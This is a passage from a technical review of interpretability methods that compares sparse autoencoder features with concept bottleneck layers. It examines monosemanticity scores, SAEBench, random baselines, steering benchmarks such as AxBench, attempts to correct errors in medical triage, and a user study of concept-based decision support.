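Other monosemanticity scores measure how closely the inputs that activate a unit resemble one another. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) examines one such score, MS, which uses a separate image model to turn the input images into vectors. A feature's score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors, with more weight on images that activate the feature strongly.

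The result depends heavily on the choice of image model. The average similarity between two arbitrary images is 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. Filus and Pokuciński found that the same SAEs also had the highest MS with CLIP, followed by BLIP2 and then DINOv3. A feature that responds to images at random would score about 0.5 with CLIP, so an MS of 0.6 would be only slightly better than chance with CLIP but much better than chance with DINOv3.

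Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, compares images by the SAE features they activate. A feature counts as active if its activation exceeds its average in training. For two images with sets of active features $B_1$ and $B_2$, the similarity is

$$\frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|} .$$

If one image activates "wing", "beak", "feather" and "sky", and another activates "wing", "beak" and "branch", they share two of the five features, so their similarity is 0.4. The score for "wing" is the average similarity over up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it.

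This score agreed well with MS when the vectors came from DINOv3, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. It needs no labels or second model, and testers could apply it to a concept layer using the same threshold. But it measures whether a unit consistently appears in similar contexts, which is only indirect evidence of what it represents. A perfect "red" unit would score badly because red birds, cars and flowers have little else in common. A unit that combined "airplane" and "sky" could score well because the two usually occur together.

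Filus and Pokuciński also describe the Feature Monosemanticity Score, which measures how well a classifier recognises a concept as testers add or remove features. The score needs labels, but it directly tests whether the information about a concept is concentrated in a few units.

### The SAEBench tests

SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues compiled in 2025, is the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. Ghosh and colleagues used eight measures from it.

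| Test | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Replace the model's activations with the SAE's output and measure how well it still predicts the next token |
| Sparse probing | Find the one feature that best predicts a labelled concept, and measure its accuracy |
| Absorption | Check whether other features have taken over part of a concept's main feature |
| Automatic naming | Name features and test the names on new text |
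| Spurious correlation removal | Switch off a few features to stop a classifier relying on a misleading clue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Switch off one class's features and check that the other classes are unaffected |
| RAVEL | Change one fact about a subject, such as the country of a city, without changing others |
| Unlearning | Suppress features for a subject and check that the model loses only that knowledge |

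The last four tests change the model, so they are more about using features than reading them. Only some of the other tests apply to concept layers. An ordinary concept bottleneck does not reconstruct the activations, so reconstruction tests do not apply to it. Automatic naming works for any unit once testers decide when the unit counts as active.

Sparse probing also works, but the choice of concepts can determine the result. The standard test covers professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. A concept layer trained on news topics should do well on the news portion but may have no unit for programming languages. Testers could draw the concepts at random from a large list before anyone trains either system, and report results separately for concepts with and without a named unit.

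### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs need to learn meaningful features to score well. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with one part of each SAE fixed at or near random values. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
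| Decoder directions kept near their random starting points | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random, except for its thresholds | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE with near-random directions also had an average naming score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. The paper concludes that its baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests can't establish whether features are meaningful.

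Saying that the baselines match trained SAEs slightly overstates the result, because the headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each test. The near-random decoder did best on naming and RAVEL, and the random decoder did best on probing. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each average came from only three training runs, so the other comparisons may have missed real differences.

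The near-random decoder also had considerable freedom to learn. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Such a direction can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any perpendicular direction of length 1. Training can choose $u$, so $d$ can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the near-random directions have almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given concept's direction, but 0.6 may be enough to do well on these tests.

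The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for readability because a name describes what activates a feature, and the encoder determines that. In the SAEs with random or near-random decoders, the encoder could still learn when to activate each feature. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had naming scores above 0.7, so trained features are much easier to name than random ones. But 30% of 73,728 is about 22,000 features, enough to supply many convincing examples, so a selection of well-named features is weak evidence that a dictionary is good.

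SAE features could be meaningful in groups even if single ones are not, so Korznikov and colleagues also predicted concepts from five features instead of one. The best baseline in each setting still came within 3% to 8% of the trained SAE. They also point out that people name and change features one at a time, so meaning that exists only in groups would be of little use. However, they present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

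### Different dictionaries from the same data

Names are less useful if retraining the SAE produces different features. Ghosh and colleagues summarise three studies of this problem. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Lan and colleagues found that these features nevertheless span similar spaces, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues reconciled the two results. In their account, the unstable features add little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that reappear from run to run, but each run divides those subspaces into different features.

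That is reassuring for someone who wants to know what information a layer holds, but less so for someone who has named the features, because the names apply only to one way of dividing the subspace.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data and showed that SAEs with similar scores can have different features. They paired the features of SAEs trained on less data one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a pair as the same feature only if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced that pair, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each case.

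| Training tokens | Same features, BatchTopK | Same features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

SAEs trained on fewer tokens had many SAEBench scores close to those of the 500-million-token SAE, and some were better. In one pair of features with moderate similarity, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both features responded to comparatives such as "more than".

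A concept layer's units may behave differently after retraining even if their names stay the same. A "wing bar" unit, for example, could leak different information each time. Testers should retrain both the concept layer and the sparse autoencoder, then correlate the activations of each named unit, or each matched pair of features, across the runs.

### Classifiers on dense activations

When people know which concept they want to detect, they can train a classifier on the model's ordinary activations. If SAE features correspond to the model's own concepts, using those features should make detection easier, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page.

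They built each SAE classifier by fitting a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For the baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier directly on the model's activations. They then selected the best method on validation data and measured whether adding the SAE classifiers to the options improved results on new data.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the SAE classifiers were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. They also gave no meaningful benefit with few examples, classes of unequal size or wrong labels. When the test data differed from the training data, they often did worse than plain logistic regression.

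One of these failures involved a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" in English with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. A test on English text alone would have confirmed the name. If a unit is supposed to stand for an idea, the unseen examples used to test it should include other languages and other phrasings.

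Some studies have found that SAE classifiers do better, which the team attributes to weak baselines in those studies. When the team let SAE classifiers use features from every token in a text, the share of tasks they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines were also given a good way to use every token. Gallifant and colleagues reported that SAE classifiers won on safety-related data, but compared them only with baselines that used a single token.

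The SAE features did have one advantage, as an independent check on the labels used to train a concept layer. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, one SAE feature that responded to ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than classifiers trained on the original labels did. The SAE had never seen the labels, so it could not have learned their mistakes. Logistic regression could also reveal that some labels were wrong.

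Kantamneni and colleagues, who include several SAE researchers, say that their results are not "a wholesale critique" of SAEs. Even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might help classifiers only a little, since ordinary logistic regression already works well. A classifier can also only look for a concept that someone has thought of, and these tests supplied the concepts in advance. They therefore did not measure how well SAEs discover unknown concepts, which is a use *Position* argues for.

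Each unit in a concept layer is a classifier for a named concept, so for concepts that people can list and label, training a unit directly seems at least as reliable as searching a sparse autoencoder for a matching feature. Koh and colleagues found that concept units trained with the network made far fewer errors than classifiers fitted afterwards, which strengthens the case for training units directly.

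### Concept cones and the missing comparison

Rocchi and colleagues compared concept layers with SAEs using image models. They describe each system by its concept cone, the set of all vectors formed by adding its directions with non-negative weights. They approximate each direction $v_i$ in a concept bottleneck with a combination of SAE directions, with a penalty for using many. Coverage is the share of the concept directions' total squared length that these combinations reproduce.

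Suppose an SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring the penalty, it can reproduce the concept direction (0.6, 0.8) exactly, but (0.8, −0.6) would need a negative amount of (0, 1). The closest it can get is (0.8, 0), which has a squared length of 0.64. Coverage of the two concepts is therefore (1 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.82.

The team also measured how well a linear formula could predict all the concept scores from the SAE's activations ($R^2$). In a stricter test, they matched each SAE feature with the concept whose activation it followed most closely, then checked whether the 20 most active features on an image corresponded to the image's 20 most active concepts (F1). The table compares trained top-k SAEs with untrained, random ones.

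| Model and images | Coverage: trained, random | $R^2$: trained, random | F1: trained, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25, 0.65 | 0.96, 0.85 | 0.09, 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.32 | 0.14, 0.04 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.14, 0.74 | 0.86, 0.77 | 0.12, 0.09 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01, 0.87 | 0.77, 0.27 | 0.15, 0.05 |

Random SAEs had much better coverage than trained ones because their directions are widely scattered, so combinations of them can reach most of the space. Coverage by itself is therefore misleading, as Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge. The trained SAEs were better on the other two measures, clearly so on ImageNet. On the bird images, even a random SAE predicted most of the variation in the concept scores, so a high $R^2$ there is little evidence that training helped.

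The low F1 scores matter most to someone trying to interpret the features. The trained SAEs contained most of the information in the concept layer, but their most active features seldom indicated which concepts were most active. Someone looking for "wing bar" might have to combine many features to find it.

These measures treat the concept bottleneck as the reference, so they can't show which system is more readable. An SAE gets no credit for finding a real concept that is missing from the concept list. It could also score lower for failing to reproduce leaked information, because the reference bottleneck was jointly trained, the type most prone to leakage. Other types of bottleneck led to similar conclusions.

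For language models, the evidence is less direct because the studies described here compared SAE features with ordinary units, partly random SAEs or classifiers, not with a concept layer. The developers' ratings of Steerling-8B do not provide this comparison either, since its discovered concepts are not SAE features. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines the two approaches rather than comparing them.

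None of these studies gave people the names of concept units and SAE features from the same layer and asked them to predict which new inputs would activate each one. A small test of this kind could use the bird photographs. Researchers could train a layer of 112 named concepts and an SAE on the same activations, keep 20 units active in each, and draw 112 SAE features at random. People who did not know which system each name came from would then predict which new photographs activate each unit or feature, including photographs of males, females and young birds of the same species.

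## Testing whether changing a concept changes the output

Changing a unit may not change a model's output, even if the unit accurately represents a concept. Suppose a layer has two units that both equal 1 when a message describes a medical emergency and 0 otherwise, but later layers use only the first. A classifier trained on the second unit detects emergencies perfectly, yet setting that unit to 0 doesn't change the output. If later layers use both units, editing only one can also fail because the other holds the same information.

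An edit can also have an effect that the concept never has in ordinary use. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(z − 2), where z is a concept's activation, and z never exceeds 1 in training. The concept then has no influence on that unit. Setting z to 5 makes the unit output 3, but it also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the result is poor evidence of what the concept normally does.

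The corrections that Koh and colleagues tested avoided part of this problem because their model's output layer received only the concepts. In a language model, information can reach the output by many other routes.

### How to test a unit

A causal test needs five steps:

1. Choose the unit on one set of inputs and test it on another.
2. Write down the expected effect, including which outputs should stay the same.
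3. Record the unit's activations on ordinary inputs, and keep the edit within that range.
4. Measure the intended effect and the side effects, such as less fluent text or correct answers that become wrong.
5. Compare the result with a prompt that asks for the same change, with a random edit of the same size, and with a rerun that has no edit at all.

For an SAE feature, the size of the edit is easy to calculate. The usual method sets the activation of feature $f$ from $z_f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decodes the result, and adds back the residual that the SAE had missed. If $d_f$ is the feature's direction, the layer's activation vector $x$ becomes

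$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f .$$

A fair random control adds a random direction multiplied by the same amount as the concept direction. If the test removes features instead, the control should remove other features that are about as active as the ones tested.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE features with simpler ways of detecting concepts and steering text. It covers 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, both instruction-tuned. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of the SAEs' own features, so each had a feature that supposedly matched it. For the methods that needed training data, GPT-4o-mini helped produce 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

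In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards a concept. A language model then gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

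The table shows averages over the four sites. Detection scores are areas under the ROC curve. "Difference in means" is the average activation vector when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
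|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers failed completely on at least one of the three ratings. By similar reasoning, at least 45% of the prompted answers passed all three.

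Methods that detected concepts well did not necessarily steer the output well. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The linear classifier was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. These results fit Levine's point that detecting a concept and adding it may require different vectors.

With every method, the model became worse at following instructions as the steering strength increased, as we would expect if large edits push the model into unfamiliar states.

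Prompting had an advantage because developers had trained these models to follow instructions. Its score also rose the most with the larger model, from about 0.7 to 1.07. Wu and colleagues blame part of the SAEs' poor performance on the automatic descriptions of their features, which they say often focus on single tokens and miss abstract ideas.

### Choosing better features to steer with

Later work has improved on the SAE results mainly by choosing features more carefully. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in the next token. Steering scores rose for all three language models tested, and the smallest model had the largest relative gain.

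Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active mainly in posts with a given tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with little estimated effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

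On Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 and the original SAE features scored 0.14 to 0.19. Prompting was still better. Random features with their automatic descriptions scored about as badly as in AxBench, so the improvement did not come from an easier judge.

However, the new labels may have made the task easier, since prompting scores also rose. Keeping only the best matches shows what a good feature can do, which may be far from what a typical one does. Jørgensen and Hansen also say they differ from AxBench in choosing a separate strength for each feature, but Wu and colleagues report choosing one for each concept too.

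When Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering features by estimated effect on the output, steering got only slightly worse. Features that closely matched a human label therefore tended to influence the output too, which is encouraging for people who want to use names as a guide. They still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see it as more useful for research than for products.

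*From Input to Output* (2026) used a language model to choose features based on both the text that activates them and their effect on the output. On 500 of AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average score across different levels of strictness by 23% over no selection. But the score without selection was only 0.14, so even with selection the result was far below the 0.73 that prompting reached at the same layer. An older filter based on output effects alone did slightly worse than no selection.

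The developers' tests of Steerling-8B had a similar outcome, with steering only about as effective as naming the concept in a prompt.

### Correcting errors in medical triage

Correcting a wrong answer is harder than steering towards a topic, where many different answers can count as a success. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edits could make language models flag medical hazards they had missed. A physician wrote 200 of the 400 test cases, and 132 of those contained a hazard. The other 200 were real patient messages, of which 12 contained a hazard. Steerling-8B flagged 51 of the 144 hazards, while Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, flagged 65.

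The study had four arms:

- **Concepts in Steerling-8B.** For each case, the team used the other cases to find 20 concepts related to the hazard, then set their activations to fixed values.
- **SAE features in Qwen.** The team trained an SAE on the 400 cases and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average values in detected hazards, or to twice those values.
- **Activation patching in Qwen.** The team computed the difference between the average activation vectors for detected and missed hazards at layer 22, and added it to the model's activations.
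- **Classifiers and a steering vector in Qwen.** The team trained linear classifiers to recognise hazards at every layer. They then added a "truthfulness separator vector", which is the same kind of difference as in the patching arm, taken one layer later.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to high but observed values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
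| Steerling: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: SAE features, both strengths | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
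| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

(The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases.)

No method corrected even a quarter of Qwen's missed hazards, although the best classifier recognised hazards from Qwen's activations with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model represents the hazards almost perfectly but often doesn't use this information in its output, and that current interpretability methods can't correct this failure.

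Most errors clearly went uncorrected, but the evidence for near-perfect knowledge is weaker. Most hazards were in the physician-written cases, and most harmless cases were real messages. Without any medical knowledge, a rule that called every physician-written case hazardous would correctly classify 132 of the 144 hazards and 188 of the 256 harmless cases, for an area under the curve of 0.83. The classifiers may have relied partly on differences in style between the two sources. They scored above 0.95 at every layer, including the first, where a model has done little processing.

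Qwen's answers were also better than the headline detection rate of 45% suggests. The team counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", so advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider" did not count. With a refined list of phrases, the rate rose to 73%, so about half of the supposed misses were probably not misses. Some of the corrections in the table may therefore be changes in wording.

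The results for Steerling are even harder to interpret because the team generated the original answers by random sampling, so rerunning a case can change the answer without any edit. Steerling flagged 36% of the physician-written hazards. If each hazard had the same 36% chance of being flagged on every run, a rerun would correct 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the detections. Setting random concepts to zero gave similar results, correcting 31% of the misses and losing 62% of the detections.

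That edit should have done almost nothing, because the average concept activation was already only about 0.0001. Most of the changes in this arm were therefore probably sampling noise, which could have been measured by a rerun without an edit. The noise could hide a small real effect, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against Steerling's concepts.

Basu and colleagues instead argue that the edits failed because the concepts contribute negligibly to the model's state, noting that 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. But about 27 activations per case were larger, close to the developers' limit of 32 known concepts per token. A few concepts can contribute a lot even if thousands of others are near zero. *Steerling-8B* reports a high overall contribution from concepts, but that does not show how much the 20 edited concepts mattered.

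In the SAE arm, changing the activations of 20 features had no effect on any answer, at either strength. The team suggests that later layers compensated for the edit. But an edit that never reached the model would give the same result, and checking whether any token probabilities had changed would distinguish the two explanations. The SAE was also unusual in that it was trained on only 62,662 tokens and had an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features active at once.

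The steering vector gave the best result, with a net gain of 15 cases at strength 10. It probably did better than chance, since at strength 5 it had a net gain of 10 while a random direction had a net loss of 6. However, the team tested the vector on the same cases they used to compute it. The comparison also leaves out the harmless cases, so the edit may simply have made Qwen recommend urgent care more often for everyone.

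### Was Steerling's concept library medical?

Basu and colleagues wrongly describe Steerling's 33,732 concepts as medical concepts from "a curated medical atlas". *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) describes a general library built from web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, with concepts from fields including philosophy, law and medicine. Its examples include "Ancient Mesopotamian studies" and "Orbital mechanics". Madsen and colleagues give the same account.

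Because of this mistake, the experiment tested general concepts on a specialised task. A medical library of that size might have a concept for each type of hazard in the study, such as a drug that is dangerous for patients with kidney disease. A general library may offer only broader concepts, which would also be active in harmless medical messages. The concepts that the team edited had almost the same average activation for detected hazards (0.053) as for missed ones (0.051). A bottleneck trained on labelled hazards could perform differently.

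### Whether concepts help people decide

Even when correcting a concept reliably changes the output, people still have to notice which concepts are wrong. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 people in two studies. Participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent in the first study, and told two species of sparrow apart in photographs in the second. Each bottleneck had six yes/no concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds.

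Each participant classified ten items with one of four kinds of support. The model was right on eight of the ten, and participants received no feedback.

| Support | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant difference between them. On the birds, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, but they were not significantly better than showing only the model's answer. Concepts did help when the model was wrong about an email. Participants who saw them were then right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

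Participants were more likely to change a concept if the model had got it wrong. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. In the email study, where it is less clear whether a concept such as "time pressure" applies, they changed 22% and 9%. But in both studies they left most of the wrong concepts uncorrected, and just over a third of the participants who could change concepts never did.

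Participants in the bird study were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On the emails, changing concepts made no significant difference. Excluding people who never changed a concept raised accuracy on the birds to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. More motivated participants may have been more likely to use the concepts, which would explain part of this gain. Bogani and colleagues think motivation does not explain all of it, because the same exclusion did not improve the email results.

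Using the concepts may also have made people slightly more sceptical of the model. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. But in both studies, participants who changed concepts were less likely than those who saw only the answer to agree that the model could outperform a novice. Their scepticism may be reasonable, since they had seen some of the model's mistakes.

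The conditions favoured concept bottlenecks because there were only two classes and six concepts, and the researchers selected bird photographs in which every concept was visible. Finding which concepts were wrong would take much more effort with the 112 concepts of the usual bird model.

### How the effects of SAE features vary

The bottlenecks in these studies had a linear output layer, so changing a given concept from "absent" to "present" always had the same effect on the model's score. SAE features usually come from the middle of a network, so the same edit can have different effects after passing through the later layers.

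In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in Gemma 2 2B using three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. They distinguished features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, from features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

The first experiment tested whether the model relied on its features for operations. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to groups of words, and the model had to give the right label for a new list. Removing nine of these features cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94% on average. Across four tasks and three sparse autoencoders, removing the chosen features always lowered accuracy more than removing the matched ones, though in one case the difference was under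 three percentage points.

The team then removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes in context $i$, the consistency of a feature's effect over $n$ contexts is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k}\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k).$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature has an effect in nearly the same direction every time, though the size of the effect can vary. Only 3 of 239 features for operations, and 25 of the 10,632 features for facts that had enough data, had one consistent direction of effect. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to promote different words. Features for facts more often had effects confined to a few directions, but still only 14% to 36% of them did, depending on the SAE.

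Given these results, adding a single feature's direction is unlikely to have the same overall effect in every context. But the measure covers the whole vocabulary, so it can be low even when the intended effect is reliable. Suppose a feature changes the scores of three tokens by 1, 2 and 0 in one context and by 1, 0 and 2 in another. The consistency is 0.2, although the feature raises the first token's score by 1 both times.

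A narrower prediction can be more accurate. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used only the model's weights to predict which tokens each feature promotes. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "ice". They removed 100 such features per layer from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, testing each feature on the text that activated it most. For comparison, they removed features of matched size that were active at the same position but promoted no coherent group. Removing the coherent feature had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs. It typically changed the token's score by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.13 or less for the other features.

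The test shows that developers can predict the effects of some features before making an edit. It used each feature's strongest example, so it does not show how well the prediction holds at ordinary activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, features with predictable effects were almost absent from the early layers and made up more than half of the last layer. Many early features instead responded to particular input tokens, so a name based on the text that activates them may be accurate without describing their effect on the output.

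## Choosing how many concepts may be active at once

A model that can use many concepts at once keeps more information about its input and is usually more accurate. But people have to read more concepts to understand one of its decisions.

Suppose a bird classifier gives a species a score of 5, made up of 100 contributions of 0.05. A list of the five largest contributions accounts for only 0.25, or 5% of the score. If the score instead consists of five contributions of 1, the list accounts for all of it.

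Negative contributions complicate this calculation. A model might have five contributions of 1, 40 of 0.1 and 40 of −0.1. The top five would add up to the whole score, even though 80 other concepts also affected it. It is safer to delete every concept that isn't on the list and check whether the model still makes the same decision.

### The number of effective concepts

In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) tested bird classifiers by setting all but the five largest output-layer weights for each species to zero. This changed 49% of Label-free CBM's decisions and 81% of LaBo's, so a list of the top five concepts is often a poor explanation of what these models do. It changed only 0.12% of the decisions of their own model, VLG-CBM, but they had already limited it to an average of five weights per species.

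They call the quantity they limited the number of effective concepts (NEC). For $C$ classes and $k$ concepts, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of concept $j$ in the score for class $i$,

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{W_{ij}\neq 0\} .$$

NEC counts weights, while L0 counts activations, so a model with an NEC of 5 can have 500 nonzero concept scores on every image if each class uses only about five of them. Explaining why the model predicted one species rather than another can take ten concepts, five for each species.

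To reach a chosen NEC, Srivastava and colleagues train the output layer with an elastic-net penalty,

$$\lambda\Big(\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert W\rVert_1\Big),$$

whose second term pushes small weights to exactly zero. They start with a very large $\lambda$, which leaves the fewest weights, and lower it in steps until the NEC is close to the target. Then they delete the smallest remaining weights to reach the target exactly.

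LM4CV, an earlier method, instead shortens the concept list and lets every class use all of it, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts in total. Five yes/no concepts can distinguish at most 32 of the 200 bird species, and LM4CV's accuracy on the birds fell to 3.6%. Limiting the weights of each class is much less restrictive, because different classes can use different concepts.

### Why random concepts can still do well

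As the experiments of Schmalwasser and colleagues showed, an output layer can undo a random mixing of the network's activations if there are enough random "concepts". Srivastava and colleagues calculated how fast this happens. Take a linear classifier with weights $w$ on $d$-dimensional activations, and approximate it with a linear classifier on $k$ random concepts. The expected squared error is at most

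$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{for } k<d,$$

and zero for $k \geq d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. With 512 dimensions, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 bring it to zero. Five random concepts lower it by only 1%, although training can do better than that by picking the five most useful ones from a large random set.

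A low NEC should therefore hurt random concepts more than meaningful ones. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5.

| Images and underlying network | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
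| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a small NEC controls leakage. Most of the rows support this, but in the last one random concepts beat Label-free CBM by 15 percentage points and came within seven points of VLG-CBM. The likely reason is that this ResNet-18 had already learned to separate the bird species, so even a random mixture of its activations carries a lot of information about the species. Developers who limit the NEC still need to test a random layer on the same network.

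How much the limit reduces accuracy also depends on the underlying network. Srivastava and colleagues averaged VLG-CBM's accuracy over six limits from 5 to 30. On the bird dataset with ResNet-18, the average was 75.8%, the same as with a limit of 5. With CLIP, it was 66.0%, compared with 60.4% at a limit of 5.

### Sparse concept layers

A low NEC shortens the explanation of a decision, but it doesn't limit how many concepts are active for an image. Limiting that number requires a sparse concept layer. The simplest method keeps only the largest activations. Steerling-8B does this, with a limit of 160 concepts per token.

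In *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*, Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) instead train a new concept layer to be sparse. The layer takes CLIP's scores for all the concepts as input. They tried three training losses: an L1 loss, a contrastive loss like the one used to train CLIP, and a loss based on the Gumbel-softmax distribution.

A softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores first, which imitates a random choice of one item while still allowing gradient training. Lowering a setting called the temperature brings the result closer to a single choice. Without the noise, scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at a temperature of 1, and 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5.

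The Gumbel-softmax model reached 80.0% accuracy on the birds, compared with 74.3% for Label-free CBM. Semenov and colleagues take their accuracy gains as a sign that sparse concept activations are meaningful. But accuracy can't establish this, because models with random concepts can also be accurate, and the two models compared here were built on different image networks.

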